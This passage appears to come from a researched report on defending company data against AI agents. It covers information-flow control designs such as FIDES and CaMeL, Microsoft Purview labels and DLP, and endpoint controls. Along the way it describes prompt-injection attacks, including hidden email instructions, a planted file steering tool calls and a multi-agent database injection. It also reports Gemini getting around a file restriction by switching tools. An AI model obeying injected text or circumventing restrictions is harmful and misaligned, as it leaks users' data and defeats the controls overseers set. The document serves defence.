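Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, extended FIDES into a successor called PRUDENTIA. Its planning model receives the labels and policies, so it can search for a plan that complies with them, and it must give a reason before it inspects anything. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, independently reran CaMeL on the banking tasks. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

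| Agent and model | Tasks | Completed with checks off or waived | Completed within the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with labels, o1 | All 97 | 81% | 45% |
| FIDES, o1 | All 97 | 78% | 62% |
| Ordinary agent with labels, GPT-5 | All 97 | 72% | 43% |
| FIDES, GPT-5 | All 97 | 79% | 57% |
| PRUDENTIA, GPT-5 | All 97 | 80% | 73% |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | 16 banking tasks | 67% | 38% |

PRUDENTIA's 73% is the most encouraging figure because it matches the ordinary agent's result with no restrictions. On this benchmark, at least, a better planner has recovered most of the tasks lost to the restrictions. PRUDENTIA used the same permissive policies as FIDES, though, and stricter ones would probably make it fail more tasks.

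CaMeL's low score partly reflects the choice of tasks, since an unusually high share of the banking tasks depend on untrusted text. In Garby and colleagues' reruns, five of 622 attacks succeeded with CaMeL's policies off and none of 588 with them on. The totals differ because some runs didn't finish. Separating the two models had therefore already stopped nearly all the attacks, and the policies stopped the remaining few but halved the agent's usefulness.

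Two of those five attacks bypassed the separation itself. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, so the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. Whoever controlled the file could then choose which tool the program called.

Current models may still need this protection, even though some resist nearly all the attacks in one benchmark. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5, while GPT-5.5 resisted all 949. The researchers warn that this result doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune, because the benchmark's attacks may be weaker than those of an attacker who adapts. A label check also gives the same result every time an attack is repeated,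 which a resistant model may not.

The designs also make agents more expensive to run. Kolluri and colleagues roughly estimated that, with GPT-4o, an average banking task took about 1,000 input tokens with a labelled ordinary agent, 7,700 with FIDES and 22,600 with PRUDENTIA. Across the four settings, FIDES cost 1.6 to 4.3 times as much per task as the ordinary agent, and PRUDENTIA roughly four to ten times as much. The highest cost was only about six US cents a task, and nobody had yet tried to make either design cheaper.

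### Writing the policies and labels

Debenedetti and colleagues concede that users must write and maintain security policies. Willison, after two decades of work on application security, is nervous about any design that expects this of ordinary users.

Writing policies looks manageable for developers, since Costa and colleagues covered 27 tools with three general ones. Choosing the right policy is harder. In Cyberhaven's experiment, no outsider influenced the agent's decision to publish, so a policy that lets the agent send anything from a trusted context would have released the board's figures. The readers rule would have blocked the report, because the public may not read board papers. It would also have blocked a harmless report on product results until someone had marked those results as public.

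Someone also has to assign the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a company labelling a real mailbox doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. Costa and colleagues also took an email's readers to be its sender and recipients, though someone may have forwarded it since.

### When labels spread too far

Combining labels can only make them stricter. After an agent reads emails from twenty people, its user may be the only person allowed to read anything it writes, in which case it can't reply to anyone without approval.

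Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, is curious about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read its output:

$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}$$

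The software therefore won't let the agent answer Marco by itself. This protects the sales figures even though nobody is attacking. By the same calculation, the software would hold back a reply that only thanked Marco for writing.

Hiding data in variables slows the spread of the untrusted label. PRUDENTIA also lets the user endorse a piece of untrusted text, which the software then relabels as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues found that agents using GPT-5 needed about 41 approvals across all completed tasks with FIDES, and 7 with PRUDENTIA.

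Endorsement reduces approval fatigue because the user gets fewer requests, but each mistake gives an attacker more. Maria might well have endorsed the supplier's newsletter, because its hidden instruction was in small, pale type. The approval screen would have to show her all the text the model will read, including text the mail program makes hard to see.

### Where the tracking stops

Labels protect data only as far as the software tracks it. Garby and colleagues found several gaps in CaMeL's tracking. In a simplified version of one, a program starts by marking a customer as rich and removes the mark if the balance is low. CaMeL's interpreter labels the mark secret only when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the mark doesn't change, so it stays public and reveals that the balance is high. In another gap, CaMeL treated untrusted text as trusted after a program inserted it into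 a longer text.

The first gap would be hard for an outsider to exploit, because the privileged model writes the program without seeing the outsider's text. The second is more worrying because programs often insert text into other text. Garby and colleagues avoid such gaps in their own system with a computer-checked proof that covers every program an agent could write in the system's language.

Costa and colleagues deliberately leave a different gap in FIDES. It stops the agent from copying a secret into a message, but an observer who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about the secret. Ayush Paul similarly got a user's name from Claude from the order in which it opened links. Costa and colleagues decided that preventing such leaks completely would be too restrictive, because after reading a secret the agent could hardly use any tool with a publicly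 visible effect. FIDES also doesn't guarantee protection against leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

FIDES as tested also didn't check the agent's final answer to the user, which is how data escaped in EchoLeak. Microsoft now suggests treating a link to any site outside an approved list as a public channel, which would bring images and links under the readers rule. Neither design would have caught postmark-mcp, because both assume that the tools are trustworthy, and that tool added its hidden recipient after any check could run.

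Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents that each ran CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The coordinating agent put the database text into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email. The researchers' fix sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. This stopped every attack in their benchmark.

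### Tasks that depend on a stranger's text

Some requests require the agent to act on untrusted content, such as paying the bill in an attached file or tidying up a project according to the comments on it. Costa and colleagues found that 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks need the agent to decide what to do from data it has read, compared with only 5% of its workspace tasks. A company can therefore expect information-flow control to fit some jobs much better than others.

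Garby and colleagues let their agent endorse untrusted data, but the agent must write the endorsement into its program before it reads any of the data. Three of the 16 banking tasks depend on endorsement. In 1,296 runs under attack, two attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. Forbidding endorsement blocked that attack but also made the task impossible when the file was genuine.

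No label could have separated the false bill from a real one, because both arrive from the same place and are requests for the same thing. People have the same difficulty with forged invoices, so companies check the bank details against a record that the sender can't change, and an agent could do that too.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A company can apply the same reasoning without tracking any data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties of an agent:

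- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change something or communicate with the outside

Within one session, an agent should have at most two of the three properties. If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised, usually by a person who approves its actions. The three properties are close to Willison's trifecta, but the last one also covers harm that involves no leak, such as deleting files.

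An email assistant could comply by reading only mail from trusted senders, by having no access to private data, or by sending only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change its permissions during a session. For example, it could research a topic on the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

The rule in effect gives the whole session a single label, so it is much easier to apply than FIDES but much less precise. Maria's inbox contains both strangers' text and private data, so her assistant would need approval to email anyone not on a list of trusted recipients. If each message had its own label, the assistant could reply to the finance director's email without approval, as long as the newsletter stayed hidden from the planning model.

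Meta's Rule of Two is aimed at prompt injection, and Meta says it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. Cyberhaven's agents complied with the rule because they read only internal documents, but they still published secrets. The readers rule could have stopped those leaks.

### Early deployments

Information-flow control began to appear in products in 2026, so far only as an experimental feature. On May 20, Microsoft (2026) announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, also has experimental support, which users have to switch on. According to Microsoft, Copilot CLI enforces policies for only some of the tools in GitHub's own MCP server and doesn't yet support other servers. Researchers are extending the method to more kinds of tools. *Flowsh* (2026) applies it to the shell, which Gemini used to get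 around a file restriction in Antigravity.

GitHub's connector can now label the material it returns from public projects as public and untrusted, and from private projects as private and trusted. An agent that has read a stranger's comment and then a private project can't post anything publicly, which blocks the attack Willison described on this connector.

But the labels are crude, because text in a private project isn't always written by a trusted person. If a company copied support tickets like the one in Zenity's attack on Cursor into a private GitHub project, the connector would label them as trusted.

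Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels for MCP servers that supply none. Someone still has to describe each tool's output, write a function that works out its labels, and choose a policy. A company that has already labelled its files by sensitivity has done part of that work.

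## Microsoft Purview: applying data labels and leak-prevention rules to agents

Microsoft Purview is a set of tools for finding a company's sensitive data, labelling it and controlling where it goes. Google and other suppliers sell similar software, but Purview is the best-documented example of applying these controls to agents. Its labels are coarser than those in CaMeL and FIDES because they mostly apply to whole files and emails. Their advantage is that many companies were already using them before adopting agents.

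Hoitingh (2026), in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026*, reports that Microsoft will move Purview's data catalogue, glossaries and data ownership records to Microsoft Fabric, its analytics platform, probably by November 2027. The labels and DLP rules will stay in Purview.

### Finding and labelling data

A company can't protect a file if it doesn't know the file is sensitive. Purview searches stored files and emails for material such as passport numbers, using definitions that Microsoft supplies or the company writes. The company can then attach a sensitivity label to a file, such as Public, Internal or Highly Confidential, and the label stays with the file when someone moves it.

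Employees can choose the label, or Purview can apply it automatically. Purview can automatically label at most 500,000 files a day for each customer, according to *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (Hoitingh, 2026). A company with 20 million unlabelled files would need at least 40 days. Administrators can first simulate labelling that many files, which may take up to 24 hours.

A label can also encrypt the file and limit what each reader may do with it. Copilot needs both the VIEW right, which lets a person read the text, and the EXTRACT right, which lets them copy it. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, points out that a label without EXTRACT stops Copilot from summarising the file anywhere, but also stops employees from copying a paragraph out of it. For a few very secret files, a company can use Double Key Encryption and keep one of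 the two keys, so Microsoft can't open the file alone.

Another label setting stops Office programs from sending a file's content to Microsoft for analysis. It now covers every content-analysis feature in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, according to Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026). But Bertram quotes Microsoft as saying the content remains available to Copilot in Teams and Copilot Chat. An administrator who tested the setting only in Word could easily think it protected the file from Copilot everywhere.

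### Files shared too widely

Copilot runs each prompt with the permissions of the person who typed it, so it shows an employee only material that the employee may already open. This limit does not protect confidential files that the employee already has permission to open. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which Brenda asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around losing her job in February.

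Brenda is fictional, but Michael Bargury of Zenity told John that the company had seen many agents reveal important information to employees who should not have had access to it. Zenity sells security for agents, so it has a reason to stress the problem. Microsoft also calls oversharing one of the most common risks when a company introduces Copilot.

The usual causes are a site shared with the whole company, a public link, or a group whose membership nobody has reviewed in years. Bertram gives the example of an analyst who can read the board's papers because someone added a project group to the library three years earlier. The analyst might never have found them by browsing. Bargury argues that companies relied on the effort of searching to deter curious people, which doesn't work when an agent does the searching.

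Purview can list overshared files, and *Security as the core primitive* (Oberoi, 2025) announced tools for correcting many of them at once. Companies with Copilot can also use the Restricted Content Discovery setting to hide an entire SharePoint site from it. This is a sensible stopgap while someone corrects the permissions, though employees can still open the files directly.

The clean-up can take a long time. IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview* cites a Gartner survey in which 40% of organisations delayed Copilot by three months or more because of oversharing.

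### How DLP recognises sensitive content

DLP software can recognise content by its pattern, by a fingerprint, with a trained classifier or from a label.

Patterns work best for data with a fixed form. A payment card number, for example, has a built-in check. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. If $d'_i$ are the digits after this step, a valid number satisfies

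$$\sum_i d'_i \equiv 0 \pmod{10}$$

The check removes about 90% of accidental matches. The software can also look for nearby words such as "expires". Purview calls these definitions sensitive information types.

A fingerprint is a set of short codes computed from a known document. The software computes codes for other text the same way and looks for matches, so it can find a passage copied into a new file. It is bad at detecting reworded passages. If each code covers five consecutive words, replacing every fifth word changes every code.

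A trained classifier learns from examples to recognise a kind of document, such as a contract or a CV. It can recognise a contract it has never seen, but it also misses some contracts and wrongly identifies other documents as contracts.

DLP can match an item by its label without analysing its text. A rule for Confidential items would apply to the finance director's email about Maria's bid if someone had labelled it. But none of the four methods would normally recognise the price once it was in a web address.

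### What the checks examine

Purview's AI controls cover Copilot, agents built on Microsoft's Foundry platform, and agents registered in Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents. Each control checks a different part of the agent's work.

| Control | What it examines | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of labelled files and emails from Copilot's answers | The label on the retrieved item | Generally available |
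| Blocking of sensitive Copilot prompts | The text that the user types | General availability planned for April 2026 |
| Blocking of web searches for sensitive Copilot prompts | The text that the user types | Preview in April 2026 |
| Exclusion of outside emails from Copilot's answers | Whether the email came from an external or untrusted domain | Preview, general availability due in early 2027 |
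| DLP for Foundry apps and agents | The prompt submitted to the agent | General availability planned for June 2026 |
| DLP for Agent 365 agents | Emails, Teams messages and shared files passing between agents and people | Supported by June 2026 |
| Activity records and risk levels for Agent 365 agents | Prompts, answers, files opened and tool use | General availability planned by the end of July 2026 |
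| Dynamic agent risk | Risk signals from several Microsoft products | Preview |
| Exclusion of sensitive but unlabelled items from Cowork's answers | Content that Purview has already classified | Planned for January 2027 |

Some of these dates are Microsoft's plans, and Hoitingh advises companies to treat them as planning signals rather than commitments.

Excluding labelled items is the strongest protection against a malicious email. Microsoft introduced this control in November 2024. If a company excludes Confidential items and the finance director's email has that label, Copilot doesn't read the price in it, so a stranger's instructions can't make Copilot send the price anywhere. But Maria can't ask Copilot about the email either.

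The rule originally covered only files stored in SharePoint and OneDrive. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that from mid-April it would cover Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in any location, including the user's device. According to Microsoft's documentation from that month, the rule doesn't cover Outlook calendar invitations or emails sent before January 1, 2025, and items the rule blocks can still appear among an answer's citations. Brenda would have learned a good deal from the file's name alone. Bertram adds that the rule requires one of Microsoft's more expensive licences, so some companies that pay for Copilot can't use the rule.

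The checks on prompts deal mainly with employees who type in something they shouldn't. If a prompt contains a customer's card number, the company can stop Copilot from answering, or let it answer from internal sources without searching the web. Microsoft supplies a default policy for blocking such prompts, but according to Microsoft's notice, it starts in simulation mode, so administrators have to turn on the blocking.

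These checks would do little against prompt injection, because they inspect what the user types. Maria typed only a request to summarise her morning's email. The price came from one retrieved message, and the instruction to send it came from another. The check for Foundry has the same limit, since Microsoft (2026) describes it as inspecting prompts as people submit them.

Outside emails are a better place to intervene. Asböck (2026), in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, describes a rule that stops Copilot from using them in its answers. If it works as described, it would have stopped EchoLeak and the three ReLeak attacks at the first step. Ravia could not find such an option in 2025. The rule is off by default, and itelio's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* gives June 2026 as the start of its preview.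 A sales team that needs summaries of customers' emails will probably leave it off. Even with the rule on, an attacker could still put instructions in a shared document.

### Checks on what an agent sends

DLP can block an email, a Teams message or a shared file that passes between a person and an agent in Agent 365. Microsoft's documentation doesn't list tool calls among the interactions that DLP can block, although the activity records include them. If Maria's assistant were one of these agents, the records might show that it had opened a web address ending in her bid price, but DLP would not have stopped it.

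The agent also doesn't detect when DLP has blocked something. It may record that a customer received a report that was actually blocked, then go on to the next step, so Microsoft tells the agent's owner to watch for blocks and their effects on later work. This may have one benefit, because an agent that doesn't detect a block has no reason to look for a way around it. Gemini looked for a way around Antigravity's file restriction after it detected the restriction.

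Activity records help most after something has gone wrong. They can show which files an agent opened and their labels, which would help a company work out what a leak exposed. Purview also uses agents' behaviour to assign each one a risk level. Microsoft (2026) says this requires a Microsoft 365 E7 or Agent 365 subscription.

Microsoft (2026) announced a continuously updated version, called dynamic agent risk, on November 17. Administrators can see the same assessment in four Microsoft products. A high score could prompt someone to restrict an agent before its next job, but doing so wouldn't recover data that has already left.

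### Confidential emails in Copilot's summaries

The rule that excludes labelled emails failed in early 2026. On January 21, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, even though their DLP policies prohibited this. Microsoft acknowledged the problem on February 3 in service notice CW1226324.

According to the notice quoted in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a "code issue" let Copilot pick up items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected, but sent messages often include the emails they answer, so the bug could also expose received emails. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* makes the same point about whole threads.

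Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February. It was still rolling out to customers on February 10 and had reached most of the affected systems by February 20, according to TechInformed. The fault therefore lasted at least 20 days for some customers, and probably longer, since it must have existed before anyone reported it. Microsoft has not disclosed when the fault began, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

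Microsoft later said that it had deployed a configuration update to business customers worldwide. In a statement in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, it stressed that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is fair as far as access goes, since the emails were in the user's own folders. But companies also use this rule to keep material out of the model's context, where a stranger's instructions could reach it. During those weeks, an attack like EchoLeak could have found confidential emails that the company thought it had excluded. None of these reports describes an attacker exploiting this.

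Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni told TechInformed that a confidential label "doesn't always mean the AI will follow that instruction". In this case, however, the failure was in ordinary software, which was supposed to withhold the emails from the model but passed them on. Even a fixed rule can fail if the code that enforces it has a fault.

Office365ITPros calls Sent Items an obvious folder to test. It tested the folder by sending a message about an invented "Project Bunny", labelled Confidential, and then asking Copilot about the project. The fix had arrived by then, and Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. A company can repeat this test regularly, using a different invented name in each folder. A rule change can take four hours to reach Copilot, so the company should wait at least that long before testing it.

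### Data that nobody has labelled

A rule for files labeled Confidential doesn't apply to a confidential file that nobody has labeled. If the finance director forgets to label the email about the bid, Copilot will treat it like any other message. IDM considers this the main weakness of Purview's rules for companies that have not classified their data well.

Microsoft's main answer to unlabelled content is automatic labelling, which works only for content that Purview can recognise. Microsoft also plans to make Copilot's rules depend less on labels. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a control that would keep unlabelled files and emails out of Cowork's answers if Purview had already classified their content as sensitive. Microsoft estimates January 2027 for both preview and general availability. The control should help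 with files full of card numbers, but much less with an unlabelled email that mentions one price.

Another gap is that, as of December 1, Copilot's DLP still didn't scan files uploaded or linked in a prompt, according to Hoitingh. It checks only the text an employee types, so it would block a typed card number but not an uploaded spreadsheet of card numbers. Microsoft has announced a preview of a feature that will scan these files.

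### Whether a summary keeps its source's label

A file that Copilot generates inherits the highest label among the sources it used. Purview can therefore now catch some leaks like those in Cyberhaven's experiment, where secrets often leaked without the files that contained them.

Kusenberg (2026) tested this in *Copilot Created the Document*, using invented documents about a company takeover. He asked Copilot to turn a conversation based on Highly Confidential material into a Word report, and the new file had the Highly Confidential label without his choosing one. This was a single test, but the result matches Microsoft's release notes, which date the change to July 1, 2026. Copilot in Word has been able to pass on labels since early 2024.

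Kusenberg warns against relying on Copilot's statement that a document has kept its classification, because the model generated the statement. The label that Word displays is better evidence. Copilot also shows a label beside its chat answers, but that label is only a notice to the user. If Maria copied an answer into a plain text file, the text would have no label.

Purview ranks labels by priority. If $p(x)$ is the priority of the label on source $x$, a file $z$ generated from $x$ and $y$ gets the label with priority

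$$p(z) = \max(p(x),\, p(y))$$

This works well when a higher label always means fewer readers, but labels for different departments may not fit into one order. Suppose one encrypted file is only for personnel staff, another is only for finance staff, and the finance label ranks higher. A report based on both would get the finance label, which would let finance staff read personnel data if they obtained the report. FIDES would restrict the report to people who may read both sources.

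Inheritance also doesn't work everywhere. Content that Agent 365 agents create doesn't inherit labels or encryption, according to Microsoft's June 2026 documentation. This is a serious gap because these agents can write and send material with less supervision than Copilot usually gets. Copilot's spoken summaries inherit the strictest label when a user saves them to OneDrive, but audio that stays in a Copilot notebook has no label, according to Windows Forum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to OneDrive* (2026).

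### Reworded and encoded text

A model can rewrite a secret so that DLP no longer detects it, for example by writing a card number in words, paraphrasing a contract or replacing each letter with another. Rahman and Kim's filter missed a simple letter substitution every time, and a DLP pattern would also miss it unless someone had designed the pattern to catch that substitution.

Microsoft is improving its built-in definitions, but Hoitingh expects the changes to affect what existing policies match and advises companies to test for new gaps as well as unwanted blocks.

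Excluding the source file is more dependable, because the model can't disguise text it hasn't read. Inherited labels also survive rewording, since Copilot assigns them based on the sources it used. A rule can therefore restrict a paraphrased report that no pattern or fingerprint would match, as long as the agent's output is a labeled file and not, for example, a web address, which can't carry a label.

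### Agents with their users' full rights

Copilot can use nearly everything that Maria is allowed to open, even when her question concerns a single customer. DLP rules can exclude whole categories of data, but they don't adjust Copilot's access for each task. An employee who works with confidential files all day may need Copilot to read them, in which case the company can't exclude those files.

Agent 365 offers a better arrangement, in which an agent has its own identity. The agent can read a file only after someone explicitly shares the file with it. If the file is encrypted, its label must also grant the agent, by name, the VIEW and EXTRACT rights. A label that lets everyone in the company read the file isn't enough.

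A company could use this to keep confidential files away from an agent that publishes reports, like the one in Cyberhaven's experiment. The agent couldn't access the files even if the employee who requested the report could open them, and the files wouldn't need labels.

Microsoft is extending these identities to agents on other companies' platforms, including Salesforce Agentforce, Google's Vertex AI and Anthropic's managed agents, and expects to finish in December 2026. An identity lets administrators find an agent and revoke its access, but someone still has to decide what access each agent needs. Organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May. If owners share whole sites with their agents to save time, the agents will have the same excessive access that many employees have now.

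## Protecting the device and joining it to the data rules

Most of Purview's controls work inside Microsoft's services, but a coding agent on a laptop can take data out without using those services. It can open a confidential file, rewrite the contents and send them with whatever programs the developer has installed. A company needs software on the laptop to catch this.

### What endpoint protection can detect

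Endpoint protection records which programs start, which files they open or change, and which network connections they make. It also records the user account and the chain of programs behind each event. Suppose Daniel, a developer at Maria's company, asks a coding agent to publish some code. The record might show that the agent started a shell, the shell started Git, and Git sent two megabytes to github.com.

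Nothing in that record looks unusual, because the agent runs under Daniel's account and Daniel uses the same shell and Git every day. In *The next frontier in endpoint security*, Shteinberg (2026) writes for Microsoft that local agents run as ordinary processes, which gives security staff little information for working out what an agent did.

The agent's own traffic isn't much help in detecting leaks either. The agent sends its whole context to the AI provider over an encrypted connection on every round, so large, frequent uploads to an approved AI service are normal. A monitor that recorded only domains would also have missed the Claude Cowork leak, because the files went to Anthropic's domain.

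Token Security separates the model from what it calls the harness, the program that runs commands, logs in to services and connects to MCP servers. The model runs in the provider's cloud, but a local agent's harness runs on the employee's computer. Eatransform's *Claude Codeの安全な運用に、新しいコンプライアンスAPI* (2026) explains that device software can therefore record programs, files and changed settings that the cloud service can't detect. Token reports that 68.6% of the agents it detected at its customers were local, but it sells tools for managing agents, and its customers may not be typical.

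When a supplier hosts the whole agent, the harness also runs on the supplier's servers. Daniel's laptop has only a browser with an encrypted connection to the supplier, so endpoint protection can't record which files the agent opened or where it sent them. The company has to rely on controls over the agent's identity, connectors and data. If the company runs the agent itself, it also has to secure the computer, the add-ons and the agent's saved memory, as Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) points out.

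### Finding the agents on company laptops

Microsoft divides this work between Defender for Endpoint, which protects devices, and Intune, which manages a company's devices, including their settings and installed applications. On May 1, 2026, Microsoft (2026) began letting customers in an early-access programme discover and block local agents, starting with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers.

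By June, a preview version of Defender could find more than 20 kinds of agent, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Antigravity. Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026) announced the full release of this discovery feature on October 29. By November, Defender could find 60 kinds, with 65 expected, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026).

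Defender lists each agent's version, device and user, any MCP servers it finds, and whether the agent runs without asking for approval. It also maps what the agent could reach through the user's credentials. In Shteinberg's example, ChatGPT's desktop app had no cloud permissions of its own, but the map showed a path from it through one Amazon account to stored files, servers and an encryption key. An investigator could use the map to decide which credentials to replace first.

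Microsoft Defender counts each combination of user, device and kind of agent as one agent, so if Daniel runs Claude Code in 15 project folders, Defender's inventory shows a single entry. An administrator can't tell from that entry which of the 15 sessions has read a confidential contract.

Discovery covers only devices that the company has enrolled in Defender for Endpoint. According to Microsoft's June documentation, the devices also need the Plan 2 licence and Microsoft's antivirus program in active mode. The documentation covers only Windows, although Shteinberg's announcement that month included Macs.

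Companies may badly need such a list. In a survey of 418 IT and security staff that Token commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, 68% rated their visibility into AI agents as good, but 82% had found an agent in the past year that the responsible departments hadn't known about. Both answers can be true, since a team that has just found its unknown agents may now have good visibility into them, but many of those teams probably felt just as confident before the discovery.

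### Blocking an agent or limiting it

Intune's main method of blocking is indirect. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026) describes a software compliance policy in which an administrator names an unwanted application. If Intune finds the application on a laptop, it marks the laptop as non-compliant, and Conditional Access, another Microsoft control, can then refuse that laptop access to company resources. The refusal applies to the whole laptop, even when the agent isn't running, until the employee has removed the application and Intune has checked the laptop again.

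The policy doesn't stop the agent from running, so the agent could still send out files already on the disk. The version in public preview in November also can't select editor extensions, npm packages or standalone programs. Cline and Roo Code, two of the agents Defender can find, are editor extensions, so an administrator could use the policy against them only by restricting the whole editor.

A set of Intune settings aimed at OpenClaw acts more directly. Its firewall rules limit outgoing connections from Node.js, a program for running JavaScript that many agents depend on. Microsoft warns that the settings may miss some ways of running an agent and may disrupt legitimate software, according to *New Local AI Agent Security Baseline in MS Intune*. The firewall rules could also affect web developers, who use Node.js in their work.

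Mhungu (2026) argues in *Data Security & AI Report* that telling employees to stop using local agents is misguided, because a central platform would take away the speed they installed the agents for. A company that agrees can instead limit what approved agents can access. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), now generally available on Windows 11, are sandboxes enforced by Windows. The agent's developer decides how to use them, and the company sets the maximum access in Intune. For example, it can allow access to a project folder but not to a folder of credentials.

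If an agent asks for more than the maximum, Windows denies the request and returns enough information for the agent to adjust it. In Antigravity, a refusal led Gemini to try a different tool. In MXC, the limit also covers code that the agent generates, so switching tools shouldn't get around it. The first agents covered are GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

On Linux, a project called Guardian Shell starts each agent in its own group of processes, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces that agent's rules. Developers don't have to change their agents' code, whereas Intune's limits apply only to agents that support MXC. InfoQ (2026) concluded in June that no security model for agents dominates yet, so a company with both Windows and Linux machines will probably have to maintain two sets of rules.

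### Inspecting each step

Some agents provide hooks, points at which they pause so that another program can inspect the next step. Defender's runtime protection uses these hooks to check the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each tool's result. In Microsoft's example, which resembles the attack on Antigravity, Defender is supposed to detect instructions hidden in a documentation page and block the action before any data leaves.

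The protection first covered Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), an account of announcements at the company's November conference, describes an extension for local agents on Windows.

Since Defender mainly looks for injected instructions at these points, it would have had little to detect in the PixelLeak cases, where the agents published screenshots by their own choice. The hooks also don't monitor continuously. If an agent writes a script in one step and runs it in the next, Defender can inspect both tool calls, but it doesn't get a hook for each connection the script then makes. Ordinary endpoint protection has to detect those connections.

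Microsoft's documentation gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for Defender's detection of attacks on AI agents. *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* (Miller, 2026), an outside analyst's report on the preview, describes it as protecting a "narrow but important range of AI agents". That judgement is about coverage, not how many attacks Defender stops. Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode, which records detections without blocking anything, so that a company can check the accuracy on its own work. Audit mode mostly reveals false alarms, not missed attacks, so the company could also plant harmless injections in test pages to see whether Defender catches them.

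Anthropic offers a similar check for Claude. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* that a company's security software can inspect every prompt and tool call before Claude processes it. The feature works with products from Netskope, Palo Alto and Zscaler. One configuration covers all Claude products, so it should also cover an employee who uses the company's Claude account on a computer without Defender. An agent that uses another company's model would need a different control.

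BlackFog's product page *ADX Vision* (2026) advertises a control that works from the device and doesn't depend on the AI supplier. It maps which AI tools employees use and applies the company's policy to what they enter. BlackFog sells its protection against exfiltration by attackers as a separate product, so a buyer should ask what information the two share. These claims, like those in Microsoft's documentation, come from the seller and need testing.

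### Leak prevention on the laptop

On enrolled Windows computers, Microsoft's Endpoint DLP can warn or block an employee who tries to paste card numbers into ChatGPT or another outside AI site in a browser. In November, Hoitingh reported that Microsoft was extending Purview's DLP to more websites and to FTP and SFTP, two common ways to transfer files.

These rules can fail without an obvious sign. *Fix Purview DLP Paste to Browser Blocks on AI Sites* (Bertram, 2026) describes a laptop that allowed a paste from a test document containing a valid Social Security number, even though a policy was in place. The log attributed the paste to a rule that the administrator had never written. Of the recognition methods described in the previous section, only sensitive information types trigger the paste control, so a rule that relies on a trained classifier never will. Coverage also depends on the browser,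 and Macs need a separate permission. Bertram advises testing a paste with invented data and approving the policy only once the log shows "Block".

Even a working paste rule does little about a coding agent, because the agent doesn't paste anything. Daniel's agent reads the file from disk, and its program sends the text to the AI service without opening a browser.

Microsoft announced data loss prevention (DLP) for local agents at a conference in November. Hoitingh says most of the features announced there enter public preview in January 2027, and advises companies to decide now which kinds of data must never leave in a prompt or tool call. That decision requires information about both the data and the device.

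### A decision based on five facts

Neither a data rule nor endpoint protection alone provides enough information to decide whether a transfer should go ahead. A data rule can identify a contract as confidential but may not identify the program moving it. Endpoint protection can detect that Git is sending two megabytes to github.com, but not whether they are source code or a customer's contract.

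A combined check could use five facts: the data's label $\ell$, the user $u$, the agent $a$, the program $p$ that is sending the data, and the destination $d$. It would allow a transfer only if all four of these conditions hold:

$$u \in R(\ell), \qquad a \in A(\ell), \qquad p \in P(a), \qquad d \in D(\ell)$$

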